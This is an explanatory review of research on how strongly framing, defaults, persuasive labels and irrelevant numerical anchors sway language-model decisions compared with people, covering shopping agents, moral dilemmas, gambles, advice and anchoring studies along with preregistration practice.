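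No people did the matched version, so these larger effects have no human baseline. People might also rely more on a best-seller label when ratings and prices are equal. The right amount of influence isn't obviously zero, because a genuine recommendation from a review site is evidence of quality. But GPT-4.1 nano was 89 points more likely to choose the product it viewed first, although the order of the pages is not evidence of quality.

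The matched results suggest that an agent may seem unaffected by weaker cues until the options are equal on the stronger ones. Sellers of similar products at similar prices would therefore have the most to gain from adding a persuasive line. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh examine more than six million listings on the marketplace Etsy for signs that sellers are tailoring them to AI buyers.

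### Preselected groceries

Agents that operate a graphical interface encounter defaults the way people do, as boxes already ticked. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* tested 3,600 agents, built on six models from 2025 and 2026, in an online grocery shop. Each agent bought six items, choosing between two products each time. In one condition the shop preselected a product, and in another it labelled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers alternated which product they promoted, so an agent unaffected by the nudge would choose the promoted product about half the time.

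Models kept the preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with reasoning set to high. Most of this reduction came from the larger models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, so the default had no visible effect once the model reasoned. The satisfaction label had a stronger effect than preselection, and models chose the labeled product slightly more often with reasoning (98%) than without it (96%).

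On the study's interpretation, reasoning redirects the influence instead of removing it. The change may also reflect how much information each cue carries. High customer satisfaction is a reason to buy a product, whereas an unexplained ticked box is little evidence of quality. A model that reasons more about the evidence might well give more weight to the label and less to the box. Even so, choosing the labelled product 98% of the time means trusting the shop's claim almost completely.

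The agents appeared more responsive than the human shoppers in the 2021 experiment on which the researchers based their shop. But the researchers did not test people themselves, and they describe the difference only in words, so we can't calculate an elasticity from it. The agents also had less information than a person would. The user asked for ingredients for a meal with friends and stated no preference about tomatoes or coffee, so the agent had no known reason to replace the preselected item.

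### The wording around a default

Small changes in how a prompt describes a default can matter more than which model is used. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models on two four-player games, with reasoning turned off in the GPT models. In the resource game, each player takes up to 30 tokens from a shared pool, and each token pays less as the group takes more. In the contribution game, each player gives up to 30 units, and everyone loses most of their money if the total falls below 60.

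The researchers filled in a default number in the prompt and described it in one of four ways. They measured the default's pull, which is the probability that the model gave that number when it was filled in minus the probability when it wasn't. A pull of 0 means the default made no difference.

| Description of the pre-filled number | Average pull, resource game | Average pull, contribution game |
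|---|---|---|
| "pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want" | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another" | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "shown by default; select whatever number you prefer" | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| "The system suggests 18; choose your preferred number" | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The pre-filled number influenced choices least under the third description, which Montero-Porras and colleagues call permissive, in both games. Under the fourth, which they call instructive, its influence was stronger than under the first description in the resource game but weaker in the contribution game. The differences could be extreme for individual models. When the pre-filled number in the resource game was 18, Llama 3.3 70B chose it with 99% probability under the first and fourth descriptions and with 0% under the third.

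Susceptibility also varied with the game. Gemma 4 31B was strongly affected in the resource game but not at all in the contribution game, so a test with one prompt and one task can't establish that a model is generally resistant to defaults. Each of the four descriptions is also a single sentence, and other permissive sentences might have different effects.

The models followed one default more than people had in an earlier experiment with the resource game, and the other about as much. A default of 11 tokens, which is close to the best amount for the group, moved people's average 44% of the way from their usual choice to the default. It moved the models 110% of the way, slightly past the default. With a more selfish default of 23, people moved 63% of the way and the models 59%. The elasticity, which is the models' shift divided by people's, is 2.5 for the first default and 0.9 for the second.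 The effect on people faded over later rounds, but the models played only one round.

### Do models treat a default as an instruction?

Cherep raises the possibility of an "overreadiness to treat contextual signals as instructions". This would make sense for models trained to follow prompts, and some of the experiments encouraged such behavior. In the grocery study, the user told the agent to follow the website's instructions carefully. In the collective-action games, the system prompt told models to abide by the instructions, and the default began with a line such as "Your extraction this round: 18", which looks more like a decision already made than an offer. The permissive wording had a weaker effect, which also fits this explanation.

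Other results fit less well with the idea that models obey defaults. If they did, "the system suggests" should have made them more likely to choose the default in both games. In the resource game, telling models that they "may keep it or choose another" worked just as well as a suggestion, though it doesn't tell them which to do. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every default in the basket game when first asked, and o3-mini turned down nearly all late suggestions. The satisfaction label in the grocery shop contained no instruction, yet it influenced agents more than the ticked box did.

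A model might instead treat a default as a recommendation, as people often do, or use it to break a tie when it has no other reason to choose. If the default is a pre-filled number, the model might also anchor on it. Montero-Porras and colleagues do not establish which mechanism is responsible.

The user's preferences can also override the cue. In a further ABxLab experiment with six models, Cherep and colleagues added a sentence about the user to the prompt. Expert recommendations had almost no effect when the sentence said that the user distrusted them, and the models followed them nearly every time when it said that the user valued them highly. This suggests that the models could disregard a cue when given a reason to, but that they had often not been given one.

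Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some agents that a default was picked at random and others that an expert chose it. An agent that treats the default as evidence should follow only the expert's choice, while one that treats it as an instruction or uses it to break ties should follow both. Giving agents a clear preference for another option would then help distinguish the last two, because an agent that uses the default only to break ties should stop following it when there is no tie.

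## Does the wording of a choice move models more than people?

Wording affects models more than people on yes-or-no moral questions. Models that answer without reasoning also react strongly to whether options are described as gains or losses, but the experiments showing this have weak human comparisons or none. Wording matters least where a written rule or a calculation determines the answer.

### Lives saved and lives lost

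Chandramouli and Gernand at Penn State tested variations on the disease problem in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026). The four scenarios put at risk 600 people in an outbreak, $600,000 in a reserve fund, 600 units of town equipment in a storm, or 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. In each scenario, the safe option saves a third for certain, and the risky option saves everything or nothing. Each has a gain version ("200 people are saved for certain") and a loss version ("400 people will die for certain").

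The six models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. They made 11,519 choices in total, answering each with a single letter and without extended reasoning. Given only the scenario, every model chose the safe option less often under loss wording, as people usually do. The gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 27 percentage points (97% against 70%), and largest for Llama 4 Maverick, at 79 points (84% against 5%).

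How these gaps compare with the human one depends on which human study is used. All six of these gaps are larger than the 16-point gap that McKenzie and colleagues found for the disease problem in 2025, but only four are larger than the 50-point gap from 1981. The size of a model's gap also depends on the exact wording. The researchers wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, and across the three wordings the gap varied by 7 points in the most consistent model and by 50 in the least consistent.

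### The students' 19 points

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 Penn State students. Before each choice, a student could open up to four cards with extra information about the options. When students opened one card or none, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% of the time in the loss scenarios, a difference of 19 points before rounding. Dividing the models' gaps by 19 would give steering elasticities from 1.4 to 4.2.

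Those ratios mean little, because the students saw each topic in only one wording. The outbreak and the reserve fund always appeared as gains, and the storm and the wildfire always appeared as losses. People may simply be more cautious with lives than with town equipment. The gain scenarios also came first for everyone, so tiredness could have affected the loss decisions. Students opened one card or none in 28% of the gain decisions but in 54% of the loss decisions, which suggests that they were making less effort by then.

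Students also chose how many cards to open, so the 19-point gap describes decisions made with little reading. Across all 792 decisions, students chose the safe option 67% of the time for gains and 56% for losses. That gap is only 11 points, and the effect of wording still can't be separated from the effects of topic and order. The models' results don't have this problem, since every topic appeared in both wordings. Chandramouli and Gernand decline to directly compare the sizes of the effects in people and models.

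### Does more information help?

Each scenario also had seven cards on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case, and the researchers let a model read up to two, three or four of them. The table shows the gap between gain and loss wording in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
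| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Most gaps shrank, some dramatically, but this doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details, such as delays or unknown side effects, count against the gamble and give a model a reason to choose the safe option under either wording. The models already chose that option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording, so a general push towards safety would close the gap by raising the rate mainly under loss wording.

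Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap, for example, fell from 27 points without cards to 7 points with four, but the estimated effect of loss wording was about −2.1 in log-odds in both cases. Going from no cards to two also changed the prompt from a single question to a two-step exchange, which may explain part of the initial drop.

Another possible explanation is that the cards complete the description of the certain option, which Kühberger objected was only half described in the disease problem. One card states how many people that option saves and another states how many it doesn't, so a model that opened both had the full description. When models could open three or four cards, they opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs. But a full description doesn't always remove the gap. GPT-4o-mini usually opened both of the certain option's cards when it could open four, and its gap was larger than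 with no cards.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario worded as "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of those runs and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose it in at least 96% of runs in every other scenario. The models may have reproduced a familiar pattern, since this version is the closest to a famous textbook problem, or they may have reacted to the mention of deaths. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

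### Reasoning models and gambles

None of the six models reasoned at length before answering. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared models that reason at length with models that don't. They gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models, six of them intermediate training versions of the open Olmo 3 family, and to 360 people in the United States. One pair was a choice between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. Each pair also appeared with the sums as losses.

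The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made choices close to those based on average payoffs, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. The order of the options and the switch from gains to losses strongly affected the conversational models but barely affected the reasoning models. People were closer to the reasoning models in both respects, which would make the conversational models oversensitive compared with people.

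But "framing" means something different here. In the disease problem, both wordings describe the same outcome. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, and a person can reasonably treat them differently. Ge and colleagues score a model's consistency by taking one option from each pair and comparing how often the model chose it among gains with how often it rejected it among losses:

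frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(chosen, gains) − (1 − P(chosen, losses))|

An agent that chooses by average payoff scores 1. It gambles for gains, because an 80% chance of winning 5,000 is worth 4,000 on average, and it accepts a certain loss of 3,500, because the gamble would lose 4,000 on average. An agent that always takes the certain sum scores 0, although it is equally cautious both times. Someone who takes the certain gain but gambles to avoid the certain loss, as prospect theory predicts people will, scores 1. A group that splits evenly on every question also scores 1.

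The human score therefore doesn't show that people would resist the wording of the disease problem. It may partly reflect indecision. In the best fit of the researchers' choice model, people's answers about losses were almost random, though this estimate was very uncertain. The finding about reasoning models is firmer, because they scored well by following a rule that also predicted their other choices.

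Ge and colleagues also presented each gamble as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stating the odds. This changed the choices of conversational models a lot and those of the leading reasoning models moderately. Some change is reasonable, because someone who sees only the list has to estimate the odds, and a gamble with an 80% chance of paying out might do so only 14 times in 20. But the change in conversational models was large enough to suggest that their choices depend heavily on presentation.

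Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training for mathematical reasoning causes the difference. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. But reasoning doesn't always make models more neutral or more like humans. In a separate experiment on reasoning budgets, the framing effect ran in the opposite direction to the one seen in people.

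### Advice without a calculable answer

Reasoning models were less steady when Zhang, Cui and colleagues asked them for advice in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026). The study covers 240 decisions in health, finance, law, and education and careers. In one, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version mentions a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version a 40% chance that it will not. The researchers repeated each decision with four probabilities, and seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

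The answer changed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of cases. Reversals between "yes" and "no" made up only 0.63%, so a test that counted only reversals would have missed nearly all the changes. Loss wording mostly moved the advice one step towards caution. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain".

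Random variation can't explain the result. In a smaller test with more conversational prompts, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to different wordings.

GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, in 63.3% of cases. The stronger models still did so in 33.4% (GPT-5), 32.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 22.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of cases. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that gain and loss framing barely affected in the study by Ge and colleagues. A likely reason is that the gambles in that study specified every payoff, so a model could multiply and compare. "A positive financial outcome" could mean a profit of $50 or $50,000, so there is nothing to calculate. Gemini's rate fell to 14.1% in the smaller test, however, which makes the contrast less clear.

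The study has no human baseline for the same decisions, so we don't know whether human advisers would shift as much as the models. Readers can notice the shift, however. Three annotators rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them. On a five-point scale of how risky the action was made to seem, they rated the answers to loss wording higher, at 3.51 against 3.24.

Some shift in the models' answers may be reasonable. By McKenzie and colleagues' argument, a user who mentions the chance of failure may be revealing a worry, which a good adviser might take into account. The argument is weaker if the user copied the sentence from a leaflet, since the wording then reflects whoever wrote the leaflet. The models had no way to tell whether the user had chosen the wording or copied it.

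Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy called probability canonicalisation. Before the model answers, the prompt restates the odds in a standard form that gives both sides, here a 60% probability that the outcome will be positive and a 40% probability that it will not. In the smaller test, this reduced the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%. The gain and loss versions then contain the same sentence about the odds, so the remaining disagreement is roughly what one would expect from asking the same question twice.

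The method removes the cue before the model sees it but doesn't make the model better at handling such cues. When the researchers instead left the wording alone and told models to base their advice on the underlying probabilities, answers still changed 22.8% of the time. Restating the odds also works only when a request includes them, and many requests for advice don't. It makes advice more consistent but not more correct.

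### Inaction and the word "no"

The best evidence that wording moves models more than people comes from moral questions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with three samples of 285, 474 and 491 people. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). All four have since been superseded. The models showed two biases that are easy to confuse.

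People tend to judge harm they cause by acting more severely than harm they allow by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The models tested showed a stronger preference for inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports answers to questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that benefits many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

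The other bias is a preference for the word "no". Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model that prefers inaction would answer "no" to "Do you leave the call to help?" and "yes" to "Do you stay on the call?" A model that prefers the word "no" would answer "no" to both and contradict itself. One question alone can't separate the two biases.

People hardly showed this second bias. 404 Media reports that, on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the wording of the question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. The elasticity, or the ratio of the model shift to the human shift, is between 2.1 and 7.3. This ratio is unstable because the human shift is so small, but the absolute difference of 5 to 29 points also suggests that the wording moved the models more.

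A preference for inaction can be defensible, even if 99.25% looks extreme, because some moral theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But the "no" bias is an error whatever the right answer to the dilemma, because no moral theory recommends opposite decisions depending on whether the question asks about leaving or staying.

Cheung and colleagues found that both biases probably come from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them strongly, while the version without fine-tuning did not.

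Other work on models from the same period confirms that the form of a question affects their answers, but also shows that such measurements are fragile. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models lean towards answering "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' moral answers. They conclude that earlier findings about how models' moral judgments compare with people's can't be upheld. This criticism applies less to the "no" bias reported by Cheung and colleagues, because they compared reworded versions of the same dilemmas, but their figures may still depend on the format.

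### Newer models and the yes-no bias

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas, with various levels of reasoning. A model answering a yes-no question might favour a word ("yes" or "no"), a position (the option printed first or last) or a verdict (agreeing or disagreeing with whatever the question proposes). To separate these influences, Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, reversed the order of the options, and in some versions replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

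Each influence has a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning showed the strongest overall bias, at −0.91, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last, though this estimate rests on fewer complete sets of answers than planned. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for agreeing or disagreeing, so it seems to have reacted to the word "no" and its position rather than to the idea of rejecting something.

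GPT-5.6 Luna had almost the opposite problem. Without reasoning, its overall pull in yes-no questions was only −0.08, so it would have passed the usual test of asking the question both ways. But with neutral labels, it scored 0.42 for agreeing with the question's proposal, whether to approve or oppose the action. So the bias Cheung and colleagues found is not simply a fixed tendency to say "no" that newer models inherited.

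Reasoning helped some models more than others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall pull 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's overall pull barely changed as its reasoning effort rose, but its tendency to agree fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Low reasoning effort increased GPT-5.4 mini's overall pull from 0.01 to 0.19. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small effects of every kind.

The biases were strongest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided. Huang measured how undecided a model was separately, by asking it to rate each course of action on a numerical scale. When a model clearly favoured one side, the wording of the question made little difference, so a test made up of such dilemmas would make almost any model look steady. Letting models state a decision in their own words and having a second model classify it also helped. These decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

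Huang's study shows that the yes-no problem persists in newer models. It did not compare the models' shifts with people's, so it does not show that the effect is still larger in models.

### When the moral facts change

A model is sometimes right to change its answer. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (March 2026), Sauter and Schirmer changed details of dilemmas that might matter morally. Each dilemma gives a reason to break a rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. One variation spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, another adds vivid suffering, and a third replaces the strangers with someone close, such as your family.

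The researchers tested 22 models, with reasoning turned off, and surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. The table gives the average percentage-point increase in choosing to break the rule.

| Added detail | People | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of breaking the rule | 8.3 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| A close relationship | 12.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 |

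On these figures, the elasticity of closed models is about 1.1 for benefits, 0.7 for suffering and 0.5 for relationships. These ratios are rough because the model averages cover 108 dilemmas and the human averages only 20. There is still no sign that models overreact to moral context in general. If anything, they respond less to relationships than people do.

People were told to answer the survey with their gut feeling, which may explain part of the difference. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that this instruction favours emotional and personal considerations over weighing consequences. Models and people can also shift by similar amounts on average while responding differently to individual dilemmas. Across dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5's shifts correlated with people's at 0.40 for benefits but only 0.09 for relationships.

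These results are a rough positive control for the wording experiments, because they show that models respond to morally relevant changes, by about 5 to 15 points in most cases. The yes-no wording moved some of Cheung's models by more than 30 points. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a model that reacts more to how a question is worded than to whether its own family is in danger would be weighing the two badly.

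### Evidence that models are no worse than people

Some studies found that models were about as sensitive to wording as people, or less so. WildFrame, a dataset of real-world statements with positive or negative reframings, was tested on both people and models, and the models responded to the reframing much as people did. This comparison is better matched than most, but the task was to judge how positive or negative a statement sounds, which partly depends on its wording. "The hotel lost our booking" and "The hotel lost our booking but gave us a better room" should get different ratings. Human-like sensitivity is a good result on such a task, but it doesn't show whether a model would keep its decision when only the description of the options changed.

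Chun and Elkins found that emotional stories had almost no effect on models' decisions governed by explicit rules. In their loan example, the lender requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672, so the application fails no matter how moving the applicant's story is. Adding the story hardly changed the models' decisions.

They report the effect as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions:

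h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

The models' h was 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in the human literature. Starting from an approval rate of 50%, an h of 0.003 would be a change of 0.15 percentage points, 0.3 would be about 15 points, and 0.8 about 36 points. Taken at face value, these figures imply that wording affected people at least 100 times as much as it affected the models.

The human figures come from other tasks, so this ratio isn't a steering elasticity. People might also reject nearly everyone with a score of 672 if their instructions set the limit at 680. The finding about models doesn't depend on the human comparison. A sad story doesn't change whether 672 is less than 680, so the normative baseline is no effect, and the models showed practically none. This is strong evidence against the idea that emotional wording always sways language models.

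It is weaker evidence about decisions that leave room for discretion. When a rule settles the case, a model that responds to emotion can still give the same answer every time, for the same reason that the models in Huang's study were steady on dilemmas where they clearly favoured one side. A harder test would drop the threshold and ask whether the applicant seems likely to repay.

### What separates the steady cases from the others

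An explicit rule seems to be the most reliable protection against the effects of wording, since it specifies which facts count and what follows from them. A computable answer also helps if the model computes it. Ge and colleagues tested conversational models that had all the numbers they needed, but the presentation still swayed their answers. Reasoning training removes much of this effect.

Reasoning reduces the effect of wording less when a question has no answer to compute. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed their advice in about a third of the high-stakes cases, and Huang found that extra reasoning weakened some influences but not others. Sauter and Schirmer likewise found only marginal differences when they turned reasoning on. In open judgments, a model may not strongly favor either option, so a slight effect from the wording can decide the answer.

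This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it directly. The studies differ in their models, cues and measures as well as in how open the question is. A clear rule could also steady a human loan officer's decisions as much as a model's, in which case it would make models more reliable, but not relative to people.

If a lender gives a model the 680 threshold, an applicant's emotional story can have little influence on the decision. If the lender instead asks the model to approve "deserving" applicants, the way an applicant tells that story can affect how the model interprets the word.

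## How strongly do irrelevant numbers pull model estimates?

Irrelevant numbers shift the estimates of many language models, but current evidence does not clearly show a larger effect than in people. The effect is strongest in small models and for quantities a model has no information about. A random number barely changes some recent models' answers to questions about established facts.

### The anchoring index

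In a 1974 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Psychologists summarise such results with the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

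For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. A negative index means estimates moved away from the anchor. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6, slightly above the wheel result. When people and a model answer the same questions with the same anchors, the steering elasticity is the model's index divided by the human index.

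A number from a wheel is no evidence about the United Nations, so an ideal reasoner's index would be 0. Other anchors may be informative. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords may have picked 2,500 because it is plausible, so a listener who knows little about fjords could reasonably move their estimate toward it.

### A hundred questions for eleven models

Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1 drafted them, and human annotators selected ones that models were unlikely to have memorised. Sixty are comparison questions. One asks whether the world's avocado farms use more or less than 3.65 billion cubic metres of water a year, and then asks for an estimate. The high version uses 10.85 billion instead. A model with an index of 0.5 would give median estimates 3.6 billion apart, half the gap between the two numbers. In the other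 40, the prompt mentions an unrelated number before the question. For example, one mentions 939 socks in a drawer and then asks how many billion trees grow in the Amazon.

Most models answered each version 100 times. The researchers counted a comparison question as clearly anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. For unrelated numbers, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20%. The table shows seven of the 11 models.

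| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning on) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% | 57% |
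| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% | 61% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the models anchor as much as people or more. Six of the 11 scored at least 0.4, but only Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-1B exceeded 0.6, and only slightly. The three most capable models fell below the human range.

Even these averages may overstate the pull. The researchers dropped the minus sign from negative indices, so a shift away from the anchor raised the average as much as a shift towards it. The measure for unrelated numbers also leaves out direction, so it can reflect general brittleness as well as anchoring. The human range comes from different studies that used different questions, so none of these figures is a steering elasticity.

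### Where in the network the effect arises

Huang and colleagues used causal tracing to find where the anchor acts in Llama-3.1-8B, which processes text in 32 successive layers. They disrupted the model's answer by adding noise to the anchor and other key words in the prompt. Then they restored the model's original internal activity at one position and one layer at a time, and measured how much this brought back the original answer probabilities.

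The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers. The model's own "higher" or "lower" reply to the comparison hardly mattered. The researchers call the effect shallow and suggest that later reasoning can dilute it.

That interpretation is based on ten questions and one small model. The model had anchored on all ten questions, so the tracing can't show whether a number that shifts the answer is processed differently from one that doesn't. The words naming the subject of the question mattered at least as much as the anchor.

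### Seven points against twenty

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, stayed closer to the 1974 experiment. The study used the same anchors, 10 and 65, with five new questions about the United Nations, such as what percentage of its members are Asian countries. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that a model gave to each whole percentage from 0 to 100, rather than collecting answers, and took the probability-weighted average. Switching from the low anchor to the high one usually raised this average. The median shift across six models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 for people in 1974. Divided by the 55-point gap between the anchors, these shifts are about 0.13 and 0.36.

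Valencia-Clavijo warns against using this comparison to judge whether people or models anchor more. The human figure comes from people's answers to a single question, while the model figure comes from calculated averages over five different questions. Some models and questions also produced shifts well above 20 points. Another reason for caution is that the models, which range from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, are small and old by current standards.

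### Anchoring in stronger models

Lou and Sun (2024) provide a better-matched comparison in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*. They put 62 questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, taken from a prediction game that an earlier study had used to measure anchoring in human players. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, against 0.61 for people on the same questions, so its elasticity (the ratio of the two) was about 0.74.

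Lou and Sun report that anchoring persists in stronger models and is more consistent there. They compared answers under high and low anchors 162 times, excluding eight questions with irrelevant background information. The high anchor produced the lower answer in only 11 comparisons, nine of them from GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model's answers varied more from one run to the next, which could hide or reverse a shift. On many questions, though, its answers moved further than those of either GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the more consistent effect in stronger models isn't necessarily larger.

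The anchors in this study were also mostly relevant. Some were facts, such as a share's lowest and highest price the week before, and others were predictions from named people, which had the largest effect. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on a coming Sunday and gave the previous Sunday's, 68°F. When the prompt also included a prediction of 76°F, GPT-4's average answer was 12.7 degrees higher than when the prediction was 60°F. GPT-4o's was 15.3 degrees higher, almost the full 16-degree difference between the predictions. Relying more on a forecaster than on last week's temperature may be sensible, depending on how good the forecaster is. It is harder to justify the models' answers when they were told to ignore the prediction, because the instruction barely reduced its effect.

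This difference in anchors may explain why SynAnchors finds the opposite pattern, with the strongest models anchoring least. A more capable model could give less weight to an irrelevant number, such as the number of socks in a drawer, and still give a lot of weight to a forecast.

### The same experiment, 2,430 ways

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much the measured effect of an irrelevant number, or anchor, depends on the design of the test. Vaccaro combined nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the expected answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. This produced 2,430 versions of the experiment, each of which a researcher could reasonably have chosen.

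The anchoring index varied from strongly negative to above 1. Vaccaro gives a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for people, which falls in the middle. She presents the exercise as an illustration and makes no claim about whether models anchor.

Two researchers could reach opposite conclusions by testing for anchoring differently. One might ask models whether a quantity is more or less than the anchor, find an index of 0.5, and report human-like anchoring. The other might mention the anchor in passing, use a different question, and find no effect. Each could repeat the test on three models and get the same result, so both findings would appear robust.

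Piloting can also mislead researchers. A researcher who sees no effect may suspect that the model misunderstood the prompt and reword it, then stop once the expected anchoring appears because nothing seems to need fixing. This selects for prompts that produce anchoring, even if the researcher didn't intend it. In human studies, the cost of recruiting participants limits how often this can happen, but another run with a model takes seconds and costs pennies.

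Vaccaro tests each version with only one question, and an unusual question can skew the index, so the extremes in these results do not describe a typical case. Some of the variation is also real, because asking a model to compare a quantity with a number is a different cue from mentioning the number in passing, and there is no reason to expect both to shift its estimate equally.

### What preregistration would fix

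Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. In Vaccaro's template for AI experiments, researchers specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, and the rules for excluding answers. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They can still explore if they label the results as exploratory. They can also register a whole grid like hers and a rule for combining the results, so that nobody can report only the convenient ones.

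The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many versions of an experiment without reporting them. A more serious problem is that researchers could try many versions first and preregister only the one that worked. Disclosing pilot tests helps only if researchers are truthful, as she acknowledges. Preregistration also can't make a narrow test general or make up for a missing comparison with humans.

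*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) followed a plan, published in October 2026, that included a rule for dropping the formal anchoring tests if a model already knew too many of the answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash triggered the rule. Without the rule, near-zero results from these models could have been mistaken for resistance to anchors when they partly reflected knowledge of the facts.

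### When the model knows the answer

Jhang's anchors were 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5, and the prompt said that they came from an unrelated random-number generator. On a version of the index that uses logarithms, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small averages, and gpt-oss-120b scored about 0.04. The small model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, so it nearly copied a number that the prompt had described as random. That would be oversensitive by either baseline, although Jhang tested no people. (Asking for several estimates at once lowered Qwen3-8B's index but raised gpt-oss-120b's.)

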